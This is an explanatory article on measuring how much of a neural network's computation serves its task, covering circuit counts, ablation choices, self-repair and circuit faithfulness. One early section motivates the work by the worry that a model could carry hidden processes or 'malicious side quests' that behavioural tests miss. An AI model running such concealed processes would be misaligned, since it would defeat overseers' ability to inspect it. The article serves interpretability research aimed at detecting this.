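# Measuring How Much of a Neural Network's Computation Serves Its Task

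## Background: the parts of a network and the ways to count a share of its computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called parameters or weights, whose values come from training on data. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the weights and the intermediate results. When a network performs a task, some of its internal computation produces the answer, and some may serve other purposes or none. Researchers in the field also want to measure the share that is unrelated to the task, or at least find an upper bound on it.

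### What a language model computes at each token

Most measurements so far concern language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture for text. These models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed between input and output, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

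Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each position the stream is a list of $d$ numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test animal). It starts as a vector that stands for the current token. Each layer $\ell$ then adds two updates, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron:

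$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This description leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final state is the starting vector plus everything the components added. A final matrix converts this state into logits. Each logit is therefore a sum of contributions, some positive and some negative, so it makes sense to ask how much each component supplied.

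Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones. It then takes the weighted average of the "value" vectors at those positions and adds the result to the current position's stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron.

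Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss compares a model with the text. To compare an altered network with the original, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities $P$ (original) and $Q$ (altered):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

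The KL divergence is zero when the original and altered networks assign the same probability to every token $t$, and it grows when the altered network gives little probability to tokens to which the original gives high probability. Two networks can have the same loss but a large KL divergence between them if they make different mistakes.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates any count of components. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents $m$ features (patterns of activation that each correspond to a concept) in a space of only $d$ dimensions, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and cite work in which neurons respond to several concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Under either account,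 one neuron can take part in the task and in something else on the same input. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, since a representation may spread over several heads or several layers. This casts doubt on any count that uses these units as components.

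### Why anyone wants the number

Interest in the unrelated share comes largely from people who worry about hidden processes. Good test answers do not show how a model reached them. Barez and colleagues list as one danger a model with "a reasoning strategy that hides malicious side quests", and add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A bound on unrelated computation would provide a different kind of evidence. If 99 per cent of a network's computation demonstrably went into its visible task, a hidden planner would have to fit into the remaining one per cent, though the bound would not show whether it could.

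### Choosing what to divide by

To measure the share of a network's computation that serves its task, one has to choose a task distribution, a unit to count, a test for whether a unit serves the task, and a total to divide by. The choice of total can change the result by a factor of several hundred.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the design of GPT-2 small and counted each MLP neuron and each attention channel (one coordinate of one head's output) as a component. Each of the 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, for a total of 46,080 components. Attention accounts for a fifth of the components but a third of the weights in those layers, because the matrices that compute the attention pattern add parameters without adding channels. If a task were found to use only attention, its share would therefore be at most 20 per cent by components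 and 33 per cent by parameters.

Oskin then asked how many components carry 90 per cent of a single confident prediction. Each component's contribution is its activation multiplied by how far its write vector points toward the predicted token. Because positive and negative contributions cancel, the total can be defined in three ways: the net sum, the sum of the positive contributions alone, or the sum of absolute values. For the same predictions, the median counts were 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components respectively, or about 0.1, 26 and 52 per cent of the model. Oskin defends the net count, arguing that the cancelling contributions are spread thinly and contain no rival circuit. That count is reasonable for explaining the prediction, but it leaves out most of the activity relevant to what else the network is doing. All three totals also miss any component that writes nothing along the predicted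 token's direction. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the net count from 53 to 24 and raises attention's apparent share from 27 to 45 per cent.

Many studies count edges, the connections through which one component's output feeds another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) treats GPT-2 small as a graph of 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLPs) with 32,491 edges. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. At a faithfulness target of 70 per cent, the circuit needed 512 edges, or 1.6 per cent of the graph. At 95 per cent it needed 16,000, about half. An adversarially trained copy of the model (trained on inputs altered to mislead it) needed 1,000 edges at the lower target and 2,000 at the higher,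 so which model has the smaller circuit depends on the target.

Edge counts are not comparable between models either. Based on figures in *GKnow* (2026), a circuit of 100,000 edges is under 7 per cent of the graph of a model with seven or eight billion parameters, so the 16,000 edges that make up half of GPT-2 small would be around one per cent there. Edge counts are also not comparable between ways of running the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines circuit size as selected edges divided by all edges, $|C|/|E|$, and runs each circuit twice. In the edge-level run, only the selected edges carry the original activations. In the source-level run, any component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, so the subnetwork tested is larger than the one counted. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, handles this mismatch by counting an included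 node as all its outgoing edges, weighted by the proportion of its neurons that the circuit includes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that ablating edges where earlier work had ablated nodes consistently lowered the faithfulness score.

Activation variance, the amount by which activations differ from input to input, is a poor choice of total, although it needs no decision about components. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned to report both correctly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. An analyst could therefore explain 95 per cent of the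 variance in that layer and still miss half of what the network was trained to do. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap, so part of it comes from the order of learning. Lampinen and colleagues also cite homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, as an extreme case in which the visible pattern of a representation has almost nothing to do with the computation.

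Counting arithmetic operations has the opposite weakness, since it hardly distinguishes operations that matter to the answer from those that don't. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) notes that a language model spends a fixed amount of processing on each token. A neuron whose activation is zero takes as many multiplications as one that determines the answer. Identifying which of the counted operations mattered therefore requires another test.

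The remaining option is to measure a share of computation by lost performance. Researchers replace part of the network with something they understand, measure how much the loss rises, and express the increase on some scale. Sharkey and colleagues report that when other researchers inserted a sparse dictionary with 16 million entries (a trained approximation that rewrites activations as a sum of a few recognisable patterns) into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute, and the figure does not mean that the dictionary captured 10 per cent of the computation. A more basic problem is that this method misses hidden processes that contribute nothing to the task. Removing such a process does not affect performance, so its share of lost performance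 is zero however large it is.

### What a remainder is made of

A list of parts with no visible role in the task usually mixes idle parts, backup copies, parts used on other inputs or for later tokens, and side processes.

Idle parts are the least worrying, and there can be many. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never activated on a large and diverse body of text. These neurons may be permanently dead, or they may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in that text. Attention heads can also be idle, even though their attention weights must sum to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that an idle head puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so it writes almost nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*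 (2025) treats such heads as wasted computation and sets out to measure the waste in each pass through the network. But whether a part is idle depends on the input, so the same head may be active on one query and idle on the next. In a test of factual recall in *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons that were inactive on one example were inactive on all the others.

Removing parts one at a time makes backup copies look idle even when they are fully active. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to how such tests define a cause. If an effect has two causes and either would have been enough, it does not depend on either one alone, so the test misses both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it occurs in practice. When Oskin removed the strongest contributors to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the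 sum of their contributions, because the remaining components made up the rest.

A part may also serve another input, or a later token in the same text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor could do without it, and ask why training still produces such features. They split the training signal into three parts. Direct learning rewards a feature for helping to predict the next token. Pre-caching rewards it for helping at later positions, which can use it through attention. Circuit sharing arises because the same weights run at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also happens at others where it does not. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and measured how each part of the signal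 affected its representation of squares with no bearing on the next legal move. The effect of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero (a 95 per cent interval from −4.69 to 2.74, in the units of their measure), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both had positive effects.

How much of the computation prepares for later tokens is less settled. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* compares normal training with training that removes the incentive to prepare for later positions. It finds little preparation in models of GPT-2's size and more in larger ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the amount depends on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the computation before an output relates mainly to the next few tokens, while on path-finding problems it carries a good deal of information about much later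 tokens.

Oskin concludes that in the GPT-2-sized model the remainder does not mainly store information for later tokens. The test kept only a prediction's circuit at one position, removed everything else there, and compared the harm to later tokens with the harm from keeping an equally small random set of components. The two harms were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98 to 0.99 out to 512 tokens. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both versions remove almost all of the 46,080 components and would therefore do equal harm even if the remainder did store something for later. The small size of the harm is better evidence. The cross-entropy loss of the next sixteen tokens rose by 0.090, compared with an ordinary loss of about 2.9 per token.

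Oskin attributes the remainder to upkeep. A linear map of the incoming stream, the same for every input, reproduces 74 per cent of what a typical layer adds. When that map replaced one layer's output, the model still chose the same token on 92 per cent of predictions. The 74 per cent is a ratio of lengths. In squared length, the usual measure of variance explained, it is 55 per cent, which leaves nearly half of the update for something else. Upkeep is also hard to classify because it serves every task a little. Computation that supports rival answers is hard to classify too. Across six models, the runner-up token received 63 to 84 per cent of the winner's net push, which counts as unrelated work if the task is to name the top token and as part of the task if the task is to give good probabilities.

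That leaves side processes, which are active during the task but contribute nothing to it. They need not be harmful. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. They also warn that finding a property in the activations does not establish that the network uses it. A side process differs from the rest of a remainder in meeting three conditions together: it is active, it would not rescue the task if something else failed, and no input in the task distribution makes it contribute to the answer. Establishing all three takes more than one test.

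### Sufficiency and use

A bound depends on two kinds of evidence, which move it in different directions. The first is evidence that a set of parts suffices, meaning that the network still does the task with everything else ablated. The second is evidence that a part is used, which requires that it contribute to the task in the intact network.

Let the network have $n$ components, and let $s_{\min}$ be the size of the smallest sufficient set. If $r$ components are truly unrelated to the task, removing them all leaves the task intact, so the other $n-r$ suffice, and hence

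$$r \le n - s_{\min}.$$

This upper bound is valid, but it rules out little when the circuit is small. If eight components out of 46,080 suffice, up to 46,072 could be unrelated. People who search for circuits still prize small ones because they are easier to read. The inequality also requires the size of the smallest sufficient set. A search that returns a sufficient set of size $s$ shows only that the other $n-s$ components are dispensable together, and a smaller sufficient set may exist.

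Evidence of use brings the ceiling down. If $u$ components demonstrably contribute to the task, then $r \le n-u$, and every further component shown to be at work lowers it by one. (Superposition spoils this slightly: a component that contributes to the task may do something else as well, so the inequality limits the components given over wholly to other things.)

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" using a toy network of six nodes. The network's inputs are two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The nodes compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_2\oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", and the output combines all six with the same operation. Everything cancels except the first node, so the output is $x_2$.

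- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one node whose removal breaks it. Nodes 1 to 5 qualify.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single node breaks it. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although one could remove 2 and 3 together without harm.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of nodes breaks it. Nodes 2 and 4 qualify.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest there is, which here is node 1 alone.

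The remainder is one, three, four or five nodes out of six, depending on which sense of "minimal" the search guarantees. Evidence that a node is used can also mislead. Removing any one of the first five nodes from the full network breaks the output, because it leaves that node's twin uncancelled. This test therefore counts five nodes as used, though four of them only cancel one another. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without establishing what role the component plays.

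Backups cause the reverse error. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of logic gates. An AND gate requires every incoming branch to work, an OR gate requires only one, and an ADDER gate sums its branches. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps all the branches of AND and ADDER gates but only one branch of each OR gate. The discarded branches did the same work as the one that was kept, but they are counted in the remainder along with parts that did no work.

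Some studies now look for the discarded branches. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. The method used to find these circuits establishes only that they are sufficient. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. A new search with the whole circuit deleted found no strong backup. These results support the claim that the models use the circuits, but they don't show what the edges outside them do.

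### A network of ten units

A made-up case in which the truth is known shows how far apart the counts can lie. Take a network of ten units that gives the right answer when

$$u_1 \wedge u_2 \wedge u_3 \wedge (u_4 \vee u_5 \vee u_6)$$

holds, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The answer depends on units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 4 does a further necessary step, and units 5 and 6 are perfect copies of it that run all the time. Units 7 and 8 are idle. Units 9 and 10 run a side process: they keep a tally of something in the input and write it where the answer never picks it up. The true side process is two units, or 20 per cent of the network.

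| What the analyst does | Units picked out | Units left over |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one unit at a time | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Finds the smallest sufficient set | 1, 2, 3 and one of 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Removes units in every combination | 1 to 6 | 4 |
| Records which units are active | 1 to 6, 9, 10 | 2 |

Single ablation finds three units and leaves 70 per cent unexplained. Removing any one of units 4, 5 and 6 has no effect, because the other two carry on. The smallest sufficient set has four units and leaves 60 per cent unexplained. Recording activity leaves out only the idle units, 7 and 8. The side process also has two units, but they are among the eight active ones and look as busy as the rest. If the copies switched on only when unit 4 failed, recording activity would pick out six units and leave out four, including the two copies, which matter to the network's robustness.

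Removing units in combination works better. Once units 5 and 6 are gone, removing unit 4 breaks the task, which shows that all three are working parts and lowers the maximum number of unrelated units to four. Excluding the two that are never active leaves only units 9 and 10. This gives the right answer, but it requires two separate tests and a search over groups of units. Testing pairs would not have been enough, because any two of the three copies can be removed without effect. Ten units have 120 triples, and Oskin's model, with its 46,080 components, has about sixteen trillion.

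The result also depends on the choice of denominator, even when the network's computation is fully known. The side process accounts for 20 per cent of the units, 25 per cent of the active units and none of the performance. A circuit of units 1 to 4 would score 100 per cent for loss recovered, even though it leaves out six of the ten units.

Oskin's measurements provide a counterpart to this table for a real network. For one prediction in the GPT-2-sized model, the median number of components that carry 90 per cent of the net logit is 53. Removing the 13 strongest is enough to change the answer. Eight components are enough to produce the answer when everything else at that position is set to zero, while eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. Searches from two different starting points usually found different sufficient sets, as the example of units 4, 5 and 6 suggests, and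 in a fifth of cases the two sets had no components in common. The eight also rely on other components, because the model still processes the rest of the text normally and attention can draw on it. When Oskin traced the inputs of a prediction's components back through the network, and then the inputs of those inputs, the set grew to between one and three per cent of the model, or roughly 60 to 170 times as many components as the eight that suffice.

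## Ablation: removing a part and watching the output

Oskin's counts rely on ablation, as does most of the evidence that a network uses a given component. The experimenter picks a component, such as one attention head in GPT-2 small, and a value to replace its output. They run the network again on the same input with that value held fixed, so that everything downstream of the head is recomputed using it, and compare the new output with the old one. In the Mary-and-John task, indirect object identification (IOI), experimenters usually compare the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

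Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a general definition of the damage from setting component $A$ to the value $a$:

$$\Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathcal L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the task distribution, $M(x)$ is the intact network's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is the output after the substitution, and $\mathcal L$ is a measure of how far apart the two outputs are, such as the KL divergence.

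### The substitute value

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, because the later layers always receive some value from it. The choice of value affects the result more than one might expect. Li and Janson compared several choices for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The last column gives the damage for the median component, as a multiple of the damage under optimal ablation.

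| Ablation | Substitute value | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9.0 |
| Resampling | the component's value on another random input from the task | 5.6 |
| Mean | the component's average over the task | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | its value on a matched input with different names | 1.1 |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | 1 |

The optimal constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathcal L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big).$$

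Gradient descent, starting from the mean, approximately finds the constant that does the least damage. *MIB* uses the same method, with up to 1,000 training steps. A random value drawn independently of the input can't do less expected damage than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants. This proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose substitute comes from a matched input and may still carry some information about the original.

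Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation all delete whatever the component's output revealed about this particular input. So if zero ablation does nine times the damage of $a^*$, most of that damage must come from something other than the deletion. Li and Janson call this other effect spoofing. For example, if a head's output is replaced with one copied from a sentence about Alice, it carries evidence for "Alice" while the other heads still carry evidence for "Mary". The later layers then receive a combination that no training text produced, and because training did nothing to make their response to it sensible, that response alone can make a component look important.

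Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) quantify the same complaint in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied neurons whose activation differs between a true statement and a false twin of it. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value for the current statement, −1 is its value for the twin, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero puts the true statement at −3 and the false statement at +3, so zero ablation sends a strong "false" signal in both cases instead of removing the signal. Mean and resampling ablation put the neuron at other points on the scale, which vary between pairs of statements and are not chosen by the experimenter.

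Layer normalisation adds a further distortion. Before the final matrix computes the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what happens to a token's logit when the ablation of a last-layer head changes that scale to $S'$:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

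DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit. If the head adds nothing to the token's logit, the second term is zero but the first remains. With $S/S'=1.02$, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. Removing a side process that writes a large vector in a direction irrelevant to the answer would therefore still shift the logits, and the process would appear to serve the task. Holding the scale fixed during the ablation removes this artefact.

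Both distortions can make the upper bound $n-u$ false, because an exaggerated effect adds an unrelated component to $u$, the count of parts shown to serve the task. Optimal ablation can instead understate an effect. It gives a score of zero to a component whose output is the same on every input in the task, even if later layers depend on that constant. This makes the bound looser but leaves it true.

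### Removing whole layers

The crudest ablation skips an entire layer, so that the stream passes through unchanged. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, did this to blocks of consecutive layers in the open models of the time. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the stream $x^{(\ell)}$ entering it with the stream $x^{(\ell+n)}$ leaving it, and removed the block with the smallest angle between the two:

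$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}$$

Llama-2 models kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until 45 to 55 per cent of their layers were removed, and then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was 35 per cent for Mistral-7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen models. A little further training after the removal improved these scores only modestly.

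The half of Llama-2's layers that were unnecessary for MMLU were still used on other inputs. Removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Even after the further training, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with the share of layers removed.

Newer results widen the gap between kinds of task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the remainder on answers written by the intact model. It kept nearly 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests and 63 per cent on tasks that require it to write out a solution or a summary. On GSM8K the intact model scored 79.3 per cent and the pruned one 0.9 per cent. Retraining all the remaining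 weights on GSM8K problems brought it back to 51.5 per cent at best. (Success after retraining would in any case show what the remaining layers can learn to do, which is not the same as what they did in the original network.)

Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers one at a time. Removing some layers made little difference, including a few early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others damaged a specific skill. Without certain middle layers, Llama could no longer give the first token of the answer to sums like (7 + 5) − 6, and without layer 23, Qwen could no longer track parentheses in code. Summaries got only slightly worse. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports a milder contrast within multiple-choice tests. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, mathematics questions were sensitive to removals across more of the network than common-sense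 questions were.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. If layer $\ell$ normally adds $g_\ell$ to the residual stream and adds $\bar g_\ell$ after the skip, the relative change is $\|g_\ell-\bar g_\ell\|/\|g_\ell\|$. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still mattered as much as the others for the token being predicted, but apart from some layers at the very top, they had almost no effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token, with each layer making its own adjustment. They also found that the model did not use its deeper layers more for harder problems.

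These experiments are small (most use ten GSM8K problems), but other work supports their results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same under-use of depth in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across training regimes and task difficulties. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) contrasts using depth to build new abstractions layer by layer with using it to take small steps along a smooth path. Small steps would explain why a model can still answer multiple-choice questions after losing many layers, even though its probabilities become somewhat less accurate with each layer removed.

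The architecture may be part of the cause. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an update of a given size changes its direction less in later layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and attributes the redundancy to the network's design rather than to a fault in training. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) points out that a layer's output can be partly redundant even when the computation behind it is informative. So if removing a layer barely affects the network's output, that is weak evidence that the layer has no role, and even weaker evidence that it does something unrelated to the task.

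### Self-repair

A removal can also look cheap because the rest of the network responds to it. If nothing downstream responded, removing a head would lower the right token's logit by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the discrepancy:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, and the ablation measures only two-fifths of the head's direct effect.

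In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads. They ablated each layer of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in turn, replacing its output with values from other prompts, and measured the effect on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause because it disables random parts of the network during training and so encourages backups.

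Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, on ordinary training text and in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven: for the same head, it could range from almost none of the head's direct effect on one token to more than all of it on the next. Normalisation, described above, was one of two mechanisms they identified. It made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest, although they treat this figure as a rough indication.

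The other mechanism is erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by adding $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's contribution, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though the head's direct effect was $x$ and no backup took over. On more than 40 per cent of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron could compensate for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect.

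Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this kind accounts for self-repair in general. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's true-or-false verdict, and moved them step by step along the scale described earlier. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. What they saw was close to a straight line,

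$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the position on the scale and $E_r$ is the contribution of a downstream part $r$. Of 81 such parts, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the part contributes more as the main signal weakens. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response here, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The evidence covers one task, read at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts because their weights pointed at words for truth or falsehood. It would be premature to rule out true reserves elsewhere.

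This distinction matters when sorting a remainder. A true reserve is idle until something fails, while a part with a negative slope already responds to the main signal in the intact network. Neither is a side process, but a single ablation can easily miss both.

The size of the undercount depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured it on IOI in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed the heads that fetch the right name until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits, out of a normal margin of four or five. They then repeated the removal while holding the main compensating heads at their normal outputs. All figures below are in logits.

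| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall in margin | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model the margin rose, so anyone judging those heads by ablation would have called them useless or slightly harmful. In the largest model about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason for the difference is that the small model has heads that normally suppress the right name by about 1.1 logits and suppress it less when the signal weakens, while the equivalent suppression in the 12-billion-parameter model is only 0.2 logits. On this task, then, ablation becomes more trustworthy as models grow. But the last column shows that the 12-billion-parameter model still compensates, and Gupta and colleagues tested only one templated task.

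### Removing parts together

The best-documented case of the undercount is in GPT-2 small, where three "name-mover" heads write the correct name to the output in IOI. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier work had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

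Gong and colleagues also prove that more careful single ablations cannot fix this. They construct a network in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone, so any score based on those quantities must rate them the same. The two differ only once the part that the backup replaces has been removed.

Joint ablation can find such parts because it picks up interactions. Let $d(M)$ be the damage from removing the set $M$, with $d(\emptyset)=0$. The interaction of a set $T$ is

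$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,d(A),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad d(M)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq M}I_T.$$

If the failure caused by removing all three copies in the ten-unit network (units 4, 5 and 6) counts as damage of 1, then their single-unit and pair terms are all zero and the triple term is 1.

A full accounting requires ablating all $2^n$ subsets of a network's $n$ parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets even without counting neurons. Testing all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples is feasible, but the name-movers and their backups together number eleven, and there are about nine quadrillion sets of that size.

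Gong and colleagues need far fewer runs because they start from a set $S$ of heads that the experimenter already knows about. They remove $S$, then remove each other head in turn, and score that head by how much larger its effect is than in the intact network. This increase includes interactions of every order between the head and $S$, and the number of runs is proportional to $n$. With the three name-movers as $S$, the score separated the known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.67 for the best score taken from the intact network. Starting from other trios of heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right trio. The signal is much weaker outside this well-studied circuit, where the rank correlation between the score and independently measured repair averaged 0.12 in twelve tests on four groups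 of heads.

Each additional removal also pushes the network further from its normal states, which can again exaggerate the importance of a part. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their effect in the damaged network without subtracting their effect in the intact one, accuracy fell to 0.76. Removing the top eight heads on that ranking, along with the name-movers, disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the eight chosen by growth in effect.

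The shortcut also depends on a good starting set. Suppose the experimenter removes unit 5 from the ten-unit network and then tests each of the others. Removing either unit 4 or unit 6 changes nothing, because the one that remains still does the job. To find the third copy, the experimenter has to start by removing the other two, and one who doesn't suspect that the copies exist has to go back to searching subsets.

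## Circuits: does the kept part suffice, and is the rest idle?

Circuit researchers avoid searching over groups of components by keeping a small part of the network and ablating everything else at once. If the network still performs the task, this shows that the kept part suffices, but not that the rest was idle. Researchers use two further criteria to test whether it was.

### Three criteria and the circuit they came from

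Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed the criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while working out how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task, IOI. Their circuit of 26 attention heads finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John, so they attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes the eight backup name-movers, two "negative" name-movers that make the right answer less likely, and some heads that supply a second signal of the duplication.

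To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin between the right and the wrong name when only circuit $C$ carries its normal activity, and $F(M)$ the margin of the intact network. The circuit is faithful if

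$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. The intact margin is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent.

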